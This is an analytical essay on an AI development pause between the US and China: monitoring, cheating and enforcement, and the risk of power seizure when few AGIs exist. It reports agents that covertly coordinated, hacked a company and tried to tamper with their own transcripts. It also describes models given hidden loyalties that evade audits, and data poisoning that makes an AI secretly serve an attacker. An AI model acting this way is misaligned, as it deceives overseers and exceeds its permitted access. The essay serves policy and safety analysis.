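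Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which two rivals stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind. It can advance through its own research or by copying the leader's ideas, and copying gets slower as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs longer than six months to catch up. In a simplified version of the model, the time it needs is

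*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*,

where *d* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is how many times faster copying is than the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *d* is 0.133 and *u* is 3.9, the follower takes 12 months.

If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has those 12 months to discover this and restart its own programme. At the beginning of the pause, detecting it within ten months would be soon enough.

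It would be too slow a year later. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. Their AI stays the same, so a secret programme that starts later, with more chips, catches up sooner. After 12 months of perfect compliance the window has shrunk to 8.6 months, and after 24 months to 5.7.

Gan then asks how much monitoring is enough to deter cheating. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If a country is caught cheating in time, both end up racing. When the chance of being caught in time is 32 per cent, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in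 three.

As the window shrinks, inspectors have less time to reach that 32 per cent chance, so they have to look harder and spend more. Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
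| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.9 months long. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. It could never begin if monitoring cost twice as much. If the leader took two months to restart its programme, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. If both countries also agreed to do the same safety research and could verify it, cooperation would be worth more and could last until month 25.5.

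These inputs are illustrative, and the dates are not forecasts. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan says there is no evidence for setting how much the two countries value survival and control. Even when an agreement is possible, both countries might race because each expects the other to, as in the simple race game.

The pause is also harder to keep when both sides have equal computing power. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's shortage of chips therefore makes a pause easier for Washington to accept. Better security at American labs would also help, because halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's ideas would add 2.9 months to the 12 it would otherwise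 need to catch up.

Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but leaves out the danger, described by Coe and Vaynman, of exposing secrets. If exposure did each country harm equal to another 0.3, each would spend at most 1.2 on monitoring, and the agreement would last about 12 months instead of 18.9. Protecting secrets during inspections could therefore matter as much as reducing the money and effort that inspections take.

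However, the model may exaggerate what a cheating country could do. Gan assumes that the country secretly restarts its whole programme, which would be almost impossible if inspectors were already watching 98.5 per cent of its chips. Gan also assumes that quadrupling the chips only doubles the speed of research, so a country using the 1.5 per cent of its chips that inspectors missed would do its own research at about 12 per cent of normal speed. If it could still copy ideas as quickly as before, the simplified formula gives a catch-up time of about 26 months instead of 12. A pause might last several years if inspectors found nearly all the chips, but Plan A's five years would still be ambitious.

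### What would happen to a cheat

In Gan's model, the only punishment for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. This threat is believable because racing is better than waiting to be overtaken, but it becomes less believable if governments think a race would probably end in catastrophe. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of the danger, the leading country would at first rather keep waiting than restart. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable.

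Scher and colleagues propose stronger penalties, escalating from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the offender's AI project. Finke mentions proposals for chips that need a digital key from each signatory, so any one of them could shut down the others' data centres by withholding its key. That would make punishment quick, but neither superpower would lightly let the other shut down data centres its economy depends on.

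The best-known proposal for using force is *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under it, a country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, attack the data centres. Knowing this, neither the United States nor China would try. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower attacked because the other could always retaliate.

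Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) soon after it was proposed, and Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their objections. They argue that neither country could destroy the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A country that expected sabotage might also hurry to finish before it came. Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because a first strike would fail, whereas MAIM depends on a first strike that works.

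Hendrycks and a colleague have since replied to their critics that sabotage doesn't have to destroy every data centre, since damaging the most advanced training run might delay a project for months. But a victim that mistook the damage for a software fault would not be deterred, and one that identified the attacker might retaliate. The objection about thresholds looks easier to meet if the countries already have an agreement, because an unmonitored training run above 10²⁴ calculations would be a much clearer signal than a rumour that a rival was close to superintelligence. But inspections would also show each side exactly where to strike, so they could make sabotage more tempting as well as better justified.

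Several people at RAND prefer to make an attack less useful. Mazarr's alternative, *Resilient Equilibrium*, would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely and stay roughly level. Above all, they would protect their data centres, power grids and other vital systems so that no sudden advance could leave them helpless. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, which would give both countries time to adjust. If those steps took only a few months, the strategy would protect them much less.

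*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This would mean strengthening the American AI industry against disruption and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls more broadly for a global security architecture that keeps competitors stable enough to prepare for advanced AI.

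These strategies need far less trust than a pause because one country can carry out most of them alone, but they also achieve less. A resilient United States could live with a Chinese AGI, but resilience wouldn't stop either country from training a dangerous one. Mueller notes in the Kreps collection that some ways of preventing an attack work against each other. Burying a data centre protects it from sabotage, but leaving it exposed might reassure a rival that its owner could be stopped.

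### Could the two powers enforce it on everyone else?

Even a pause limited to the United States and China would eventually require them to restrain others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

A third state's attempt to build AGI would be easier to stop than China's. It would need many thousands of chips from suppliers that Washington and Beijing could largely control between them. They could also inspect a third country's data centres without opening their own, which would avoid the hardest part of mutual verification. Taiwan is the difficult case because it has the chip factories most important to any such arrangement and China claims the island, so joint inspections there would require Beijing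 and Washington to set aside their most dangerous dispute.

If a state got the chips anyway, sanctions and then sabotage would be more credible threats than they are between the superpowers, because a new AGI project might depend on one or two large sites and most governments could do little to retaliate. But an attack on Russia or India, which have nuclear weapons, would carry many of the same dangers as one on China. The two powers might also disagree about whom to punish. Washington would hesitate to sabotage a British laboratory at China's request, and Beijing might protect a friendly government that had broken the rules.

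None of this would reliably catch someone running a stolen copy, so the two powers could probably enforce a ban on building AGI against most countries, but not one on possessing it. To keep others from getting a copy, they would mainly have to stop their own labs from losing or publishing the weights.

Legal powers also help only if governments use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

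### How an agreement should end

A pause with no planned ending might collapse when one country loses patience. Alexander argues that Plan A has to achieve its aims within a decade or two because arms agreements rarely last much longer, hidden chips become more dangerous with time, and ordinary computers will eventually be able to train dangerous AI. He points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

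Finke's *Objectives and Exit* reviews agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None specifies how members would know that they had achieved the agreement's purpose and could stop. Most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. That works for a ban on biological weapons, which most governments want to be permanent, but many supporters of an AI pause want it to end once AI is safe.

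Each way of deciding when that has happened has drawbacks. Everyone can see when a fixed term is over, but companies could spend the final year preparing to restart at full speed, whether or not AI had become safer. A known end date also weakens the reasons to cooperate before it, as a known final round does in the repeated race game. Experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might reject their verdict. If the pause ended only after a period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted to prolong it could cause an accident.

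Finke recommends a five-year pause, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the pause for two years or end it. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, for example if a country outside the agreement was about to catch up. The notice would give other members time to react to an open withdrawal, but presumably not to secret cheating.

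This is more realistic than asking governments to decide now what safe AGI would look like. But five years is more than three times as long as the pause in Gan's main example, so lasting that long would require cheap monitoring and very few hidden chips. Finke also assumes that members could not shut down one another's AI projects, so the main penalty for breaking the rules would be damage to a country's reputation.

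Excluded countries would also need a way out of the restriction. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, although the nuclear powers had not disarmed as they had promised. A government that gave up AGI on similar terms might never get another chance to build it. Excluded countries would have more reason to accept a restriction if the United States and China stated from the start when, or after which safety tests, they could have their own AGI.

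## How someone could seize power if only a few AGIs exist

A restriction that worked would leave AGI in very few hands, which might make it easier for someone to seize power. The argument has four premises:

1. Only a few AGIs exist.
2. Each can do the work of the people whose cooperation a ruler needs.
3. Whoever controls one can direct that work without anyone else's consent.
4. Nobody outside has an AGI, or anything else, strong enough to resist.

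### Why rulers have needed other people

In July 2016 part of the Turkish military sent tanks and troops into Istanbul and Ankara to seize power. The attempt soon faltered because loyal forces organised against it and many civilians resisted, according to Small Wars Journal. People can also obstruct a ruler who already holds office. A president who wants to arrest the opposition needs officials to draw up the orders and police to carry them out, and any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist.

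Large plots are also hard to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it. A plot that needs 200 people then has about a 2 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs five has about a 90 per cent chance. If an AGI could do the work of the other 195 people, the plot would be much more likely to stay secret.

AGI could replace planners, analysts and censors before it replaced soldiers. A plotter without obedient drones or robots would still need some armed people, though perhaps not many. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

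The number of AGIs matters because opponents of a power grab could use another AGI to uncover the plot, defend their computers or keep the government running. But how many copies each side can run also matters. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post with the same title as Hadshar's, points out that open weights spread the models, but running them at scale still takes chips and data centres that few companies control. A thousand small groups with one AGI each might not be able to resist a government running a million copies.

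A chief executive also wouldn't automatically have sole control of an AGI. Today, they need engineers to run a large computing job and security staff to ignore it. They would still lack sole control if dangerous requests needed several people's approval, or if the AGI refused unlawful orders from anyone.

The premise about outside resistance is the hardest to judge. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that the checks within and between states and companies work "only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious and argues that concentration of power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting the concentration would fail. For example,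 a president whose whole staff is AI can still lose an election, unless something stops the election from working.

### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research group Forethought, is the main study of what might remove those corrections. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons development. It finds that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to stage a coup with such AI, and that they could do so even in an established democracy.

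One way a leader could seize power is by using an AI workforce loyal only to them. Civil servants can resign rather than break the law, but an AI trained to put the leader first would carry out illegal orders as readily as legal ones. This loyalty could be built in openly, since a defence ministry might want systems that obey the commander-in-chief without delay. AGI would also make purges easier. After the failed coup in Turkey, President Erdoğan purged soldiers, civil servants and judges. A government normally loses the skills of the people it purges, but a leader with AGI could replace them overnight, and could replace striking workers too.

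A system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its users and the law while advancing the interests of someone they didn't know about. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models. These loyalties evade *black-box auditing*, in which testers see only a model's answers. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Both examples fall far short of a coup, but once AI systems build their own successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached the systems that run an army.

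*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that such an AI could cause a catastrophe only if the loyalty works as its author intended, the AI can conceal it, and the AI is somewhere it can do great harm. The essay predicts that all three conditions will be met within a few years, though concealment is the least certain. It also argues that secret loyalties are easier to find than bad goals that arise by accident, because auditors know roughly whom to suspect. It estimates that auditors should first check about 25 people, such as company heads and senior officials, with perhaps 500 to 2,000 more if they include technical insiders. Someone also has to instruct an AI to do the tampering, so a record of what staff ask their AI systems to do might expose it.

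The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. If a few people could use much better AI than everyone else, they would have better strategists, hackers and propagandists than the institutions meant to stop them. Restricting a model for good reasons can also give a few people this advantage. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Claude Mythos made some kinds of coup more plausible by reducing the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. Anthropic withheld the model for good defensive reasons, but an official who wanted sole use of an AGI could give the same reasons.

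Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for each mechanism. Against openly loyal systems, they want developers and governments to establish that AI must follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Against secret loyalties, they want independent audits of models and security strict enough that no executive acting alone can tamper with training. To prevent exclusive access, they want several independent parties to have powerful capabilities, and armed forces to buy AI from more than one supplier. They also advise governments against merging all development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

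An AI that refuses illegal orders would serve the same purpose as an officer who refuses them, and it might be more consistent. But in a constitutional crisis both sides usually claim the law supports them, and a leader who disliked the AI's answer could have it retrained. Refusals therefore help only if changing the model requires several people to agree.

### Would the AI obey?

One objection is that a coup by people would at least be better than a takeover by AI with its own goals. If someone used AI to seize a country and the AI then handed over the power, it would have done what it was told. According to a reply in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, this would be some evidence of good alignment. But a plotter would have to trust the AI with the means of seizing power and couldn't easily use people to supervise it, so an AI with its own goals could take over instead.

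There is already evidence for this worry. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board in 2026, hacked the company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A careful plotter would see this as a reason to wait, but a reckless one might go ahead and expose everyone else to both dangers.

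### Taking power without a coup

An elected leader might seize power gradually, without a military coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, notes that democracies now erode more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because soldiers overthrow them. A gradual takeover doesn't require plotters to agree on a date, and it may involve no single order shocking enough for officials to refuse.

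In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which elections continue. The candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people hear and believe. Governments currently have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy, educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would largely disappear.

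*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the opposing case, that people would keep the power to vote and regulate. They could forbid AI in critical sectors, let companies grow only if they had a good record, or require different training methods so that AI systems didn't all share the same goals. This is a good reply as long as voters can tell what is happening and elections come often enough to matter. It is weaker if most voters get their political information from AI systems owned by the companies those voters are trying to regulate.

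### A leader turns a national project inward

A head of state starts with more power than anyone else. He or she commands the armed forces, appoints many of the people who run a national AI project, and can classify what it does. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. A president can't use a nuclear arsenal to win a political struggle at home, since threatening to bomb one's own cities would be absurd. Superintelligence would be useful both for that struggle and for fighting other countries. The nuclear cartel never faced this problem, so we can't learn how to handle it from that cartel's record.

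The danger would take a different form in China, which has no competitive national elections for a leader to overturn. But its leader still depends on the Communist Party, the army and millions of officials, and AGI could reduce that dependence. Senior party members therefore have their own reasons to want control of AGI to be divided.

According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, both countries also face the problem that rulers need armies but fear them, because the force that protects a government can overthrow it. Replacing human soldiers with AI would still leave the ruler dependent on the AI and on the company that supplied it.

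### A company's leaders take control

Company leaders may understand their systems better than any official does, but they have no army. To seize power, they would have to place AI systems loyal to them inside the government, or become so rich and necessary that officials deferred to them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) distinguishes deliberate seizure from an unplanned kind, in which a government relies on a company's AI for critical operations until it can no longer refuse the company anything.

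Hadshar imagines how the two could merge. A fictional company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats on an American council that oversees all AI development, and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power, but the proposal fails because of economic models in which blocking the merger lets China overtake the United States. Apex doesn't need to break into anything, because it provides the information that other people use to decide.

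No company today earns even 1 per cent of world output, and American AI companies compete fiercely. Apex's position would have been much harder to reach if the council had bought its advisers from three rival firms.

### One of the two powers overtakes the other

Two AGI powers that start out nearly equal may not stay that way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if growth keeps speeding up, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when both sides follow the same path. For example, the leader's capability might double in 12 months, then in six, then in three, and so on, while the follower does the same six months later.

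| Months from the start | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 times |

If both had doubled steadily once a year, the leader would have stayed about 1.4 times as capable throughout.

Chan and colleagues think accelerating growth is possible. They cite estimates that if AI did all AI research and nothing else held it back, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. But they call the evidence on compute shortages mixed, and training runs can take three months or more. If every doubling needed a new run of that length, the scenario in the bottom row of the table could not happen.

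A country that pulled ahead could *outgrow* the rest of the world, meaning that its economy would become larger than all the others combined. It might not need to conquer anyone, which nuclear weapons would make very dangerous. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its economy every year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, it would have 99 per cent of world output in under nine years. But it would have to keep its technology to itself all that time, and trade alone would probably spread some of the growth.

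Space offers another route to seizing power. In a November 2026 podcast episode, Forethought discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that lead to shut rivals out of space or even break nuclear deterrence. Avi Parrack, one of the speakers, expects the United States to build the capability but not use it, though Beijing could hardly count on that restraint.

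### An outsider captures one of the few systems

Stealing a copy of an AGI gives it to one more party, which is mainly a misuse problem. Someone who instead captures the AGI a government is already running can also use that government's chips and the trust people place in the system.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers attacks that corrupt an AI's training data so that the AI secretly serves the attacker. Foreign governments would be well placed to try this. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects several of them to have agents inside the leading companies by the time AI research is automated. A government that corrupted a widely used American model could gain great influence while Washington remained largely unaware of it. If the same few systems ran most ministries, banks and armies, one successful attack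 would affect nearly all of them.

### What joint restriction and secrecy change

| Who seizes power | What a joint restriction does to the risk |
|---|---|
| **Head of state or official** | Raises it. Governments take closer control of AGI, and domestic opponents have fewer other systems to turn to. |
| **Company leaders** | Could go either way. Officials watch the labs more closely, but fewer competitors remain to expose one. |
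| **One of the two powers** | Makes it worse if it happens, since no third holder could help the loser. Regular contact might give some warning. |
| **Outsider** | Makes theft less likely, because labs guard their weights better, but makes each system more valuable to capture. |

A joint restriction would most clearly increase the risk of government officials seizing power. Hadshar notes that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. The restriction would require a lot of oversight. To keep its promise to China, the US government would need powers to inspect American labs, block releases and decide who could work on AGI, and a president could use all of these powers against domestic opponents.

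Secrecy adds to the danger. Keeping AGI from other countries means hiding weights and training methods from foreign spies, but classification usually covers much more. An engineer who noticed that a new model took orders only from the president's office might go to prison for telling a senator. The senator might lack the clearance to ask, and a court might agree that the details were too sensitive for it to hear. The people planning a seizure would have full access to the same information.

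Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". This would make abuses much easier to spot, but other countries would also learn how to build AGI, which a joint restriction is meant to prevent. Governments that kept training methods secret could still publish whose instructions an AGI follows and which orders it must refuse. Citizens would most need to know this, and it would do little to help a foreign lab.

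### Two powers ruling over everyone else

Even if nobody staged a coup, the 190 or so other countries might have good reason to object to a world in which only two had AGI. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never interferes. By this standard, the two countries could dominate everyone else while treating them generously.

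*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives a more practical test with three parts: AI helps a few actors acquire power, others lose theirs, and the result becomes entrenched. A two-power monopoly would clearly meet the first part, and probably the second, because other governments would rely on AGI they didn't control. Suppose Kenya's trade ministry used an American AGI to prepare for trade negotiations with the United States. Kenya's negotiators couldn't know whether the advice was honest. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, called the global south "incredibly vulnerable" to the centralisation of AI resources in richer countries, which could act and respond much faster than everyone else.

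Entrenchment would depend on whether the restriction had a planned end. If the two powers could renew it forever, it would resemble an empire they ruled jointly. People in excluded countries might still become richer and healthier than they are now, as Hadshar allows, but they would have no say in whether this continued.

Closer cooperation between Washington and Beijing would also weaken the protection that smaller countries get from playing one against the other. Each power might agree to overlook what the other did to its neighbours.

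### Whether two rivals would check each other

The usual argument that two AGI powers would keep each other from dominating the world is fair as long as they stay roughly equal in strength. It is much less convincing about a seizure of power inside either country. China would not use its AGI to defend American courts, and Beijing might welcome an American crisis or prefer dealing with a single strongman. A foreign rival can also make a domestic seizure easier, because a leader can say that the emergency leaves no time for the usual procedures, which is roughly how Apex got its merger.

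Rival companies in the same country would be more useful. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests that a government suspicious of one lab's model could have models from several labs work on the same problem and check each other. A hidden loyalty should show up as a discrepancy, since the same person is unlikely to have tampered with all of them. The method fails if someone has tampered with them all, or if one company's AI becomes so much better that the others can't follow what it is doing. According to the essay, one company will more likely than not pull ahead in this way, so relying on cross-checking alone would be unwise.

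### Laws, divided command and guarded sites

According to the LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration*, democracies prevent coups more through legitimacy, professional norms and the many officials who can block an order than by setting one armed force against another. These safeguards depend on a plotter needing many people. If AGI removes that need, governments would have to build the same obstacles into the AI project, for example by requiring several people to authorise any consequential action and letting auditors confirm which model is running.

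*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds oversight bodies that can compel evidence, human power to override AI in high-stakes decisions, and expiry dates on any authority a government gives to AI. It also proposes public AI infrastructure, so that governments and citizens don't depend entirely on private suppliers. A legislature with its own AGI could use it to check information from the executive's AGI.

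*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* says that dividing control works only if no single coalition can disable every way of recovering control. Suppose a legislature can order an AGI shut down, a court can cancel a commander's access, and the army can switch to a backup system. If all three actions have to go through the same cloud company, its chief executive can block them all. If the backup runs on the army's own hardware, a plotter has to win over someone in the army as well.

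These measures could make seizing power much harder, but the people they constrain may be able to remove them. A president might replace the auditors or declare an emergency, and a company's board might be loyal to its founder. Such rules would be easier to pass before AGI exists, while nobody knows who would benefit from breaking them.

A restriction would also leave only a handful of AGI sites, which are easier to guard and inspect than hundreds. This helps most against thieves and foreign agents. Inspectors stationed permanently at five data centres, even foreign ones, might discover a secret training run there, whoever had ordered it. But neither government would let the other judge whether its leader was using AGI lawfully. Judging that would take domestic inspectors whom the leader couldn't dismiss and who had the right to report to the legislature and the courts.

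## How many holders would be safest

Adding holders makes misuse more likely but makes it harder for anyone to seize power. If both dangers are real, the safest number of AGIs could be anywhere from one to thousands. A simple model illustrates what that number depends on, though its inputs are invented because nobody has measured either risk.

### A model of the trade-off

Suppose there are *n* similar, independent holders, and each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe through misuse in any given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

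1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which is about *np* when the result is small. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a seizure is *s* with one holder and *s*/*n* with *n* of them, because every extra holder is someone who could resist. The two risks together come to about

*np* + *s*/*n*.

This total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at *n* = √(*s*/*p*). If *s* is 10 per cent, the safest number is ten when *p* is 0.1 per cent and about three when *p* is 1 per cent. If *p* equals *s*, the safest number is one. The table keeps *s* at 10 per cent and uses the exact formula for misuse.

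| Holders | Total yearly risk if *p* is 0.1% | Total yearly risk if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 10.6% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 9.6% | 63.5% |

Getting the number slightly wrong adds little risk. When *p* is 0.1 per cent, five holders or 20 would bring a risk of about 2.5 per cent instead of 2. But 100 holders would be almost as risky as one.

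Washington and Beijing would have to decide whether to tolerate a third holder. In this model, a third holder cuts the seizure risk from *s*/2 to *s*/3, so it makes the world safer if its own yearly chance of misuse is below *s*/6, or about 1.7 per cent here. This threshold falls with each additional holder, to 0.8 per cent for the fourth and 0.09 per cent for the eleventh.

Even the best number of holders might not be safe enough, because a risk of 2 per cent a year adds up to about 45 per cent over 30 years. Making each holder less dangerous could matter more than choosing how many there are. The lowest possible total risk is 2√(*sp*), so cutting *p* to a quarter of its value would halve that minimum.

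### Where the model fails

Real holders are not all equally dangerous, so it makes more sense to judge newcomers one at a time than to aim for a particular number of holders. A careful group of European governments might easily pass the 1.7 per cent test, but a cult that wanted mass deaths would fail any test.

The holders' risks are also linked. If ten countries ran copies of the same American model, one hidden loyalty or security flaw could compromise all ten, and the seizure risk might stay near 10 per cent instead of falling to 1 per cent. Misuse can spread too, because other holders can copy an attack that has worked once.

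Ten holders are a poor check on one another if one is far ahead. Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would make a market just as concentrated. If one holder had 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and nine others split the rest, the power would be as concentrated as it would be among about 1.2 equal holders, and the seizure risk would be about 8 per cent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which AI progress accelerates so much that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government.

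Not everyone accepts that more holders make seizure harder. A commenter in *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* imagines 100 AGIs, most of them belonging to governments, none with more than half of the total power and ideally none with more than a fifth. If one tried to destroy everything, the commenter argues, the other 99 would stop it. The reply is that this arrangement would be too unstable to last more than a few years, because blowing things up is much easier than making things that survive being blown up.

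Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that as self-improving AGIs spread, their owners face a prisoner's dilemma with more and more players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. He thinks the world could survive a handful of AGIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely. On this view, having fewer holders is safer because each additional one makes both misuse and seizure more likely.

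One reader objects that if a first strike could win so completely, the first country with AGI could have used that power to stop others from getting it. But that country might hesitate until several others had AGI, as Herd expects. A stronger objection is that attackers may not have such an advantage outside biology. Another reader points out that an aggressor among nuclear powers faces a natural alliance of all the others, and that this alliance grows with the number of holders.

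The model also treats the two kinds of catastrophe as equally bad, but a seizure might be permanent, while a country can recover from most cyberattacks. If a seizure were ten times as bad as a misuse catastrophe, the safest number would be about three times as large, or ten holders instead of three when *p* is 1 per cent. This adjustment makes less sense for biological weapons, since nobody can reverse a pandemic that kills a billion people.

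Finally, *p* can fall as defences improve. If it fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent over a decade, the safest number of holders would rise from three to ten. That is a reason to begin with few and admit more later. But the existing holders would decide when to admit others, and they would have a strong incentive to delay.

### One project, two projects or thousands

A single AGI looks like nearly the worst choice in the table, but one built jointly by the US and China would be harder for a single leader to seize, because both governments would have to agree before anyone could use it. If *p* is 1 per cent, two rival projects carry a total risk of 7 per cent, so a joint project would be safer if shared control cut the seizure risk from 10 per cent to below 6. Shared control might do that against a plot by one government, but it would not protect other countries from the two governments acting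 together.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a similar merger among Western developers and tentatively concludes that it would do more harm than good. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose a hidden loyalty, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems to outsiders. It would also be closer to the US government, since several projects would all have to deal with the same president. Rules could require it to share access, but governments can repeal such rules more easily than they can abolish competition between projects.

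Merging projects would not clearly improve security either. It would leave fewer systems to protect, but give thieves more reason to attack them. Forethought expects that centralising Western development would make China speed up and try harder to steal the model weights. Including China would remove much of that problem, but leave the world with even fewer independent developers. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

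Two rival national projects give each country a check on the other, but not on its own leaders. If half of the 10 per cent seizure risk comes from leaders taking over their own countries, and a foreign AGI does nothing to prevent that, a second project would lower the risk only to 7.5 per cent, not 5. Racing might also make the rivals careless, which would increase misuse and the danger of losing control of the AI. The model does not include the danger of losing control.

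Having several companies in each country would help with the domestic part of the problem. A joint restriction could exclude other countries without reducing the United States and China to one lab each, as long as every lab could protect its model weights. That arrangement would probably be safer than two national monopolies.

If someone published an AGI's weights, thousands of groups could run it. If each of 1,000 holders had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe through misuse, the chance of at least one catastrophe a year would be 63 per cent. If each holder's chance were one in a million, the total would be only 0.1 per cent. Supporters of open weights can therefore be right if almost nobody would misuse an AGI successfully, but they would be wrong if even a small number of users were dangerous. Open weights also do less to prevent seizure than the number of holders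 suggests, because most holders could run only a few copies.

### What each position takes for granted

A commenter on *How powerful AIs get cheap* argues for a tight restriction, hoping that the United States and China will agree, out of self-interest, that only they may develop dangerous AGI. The argument depends on the restriction lasting. The commenter thinks such an agreement is unlikely now, but that this could change if governments recognise how severe the dangers of proliferation are.

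In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner thinks that keeping advanced AI to a few holders can't last for long. She agrees that terrorists could use it to cause a catastrophe, but points out that the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. She compares this to a world in which making a small nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

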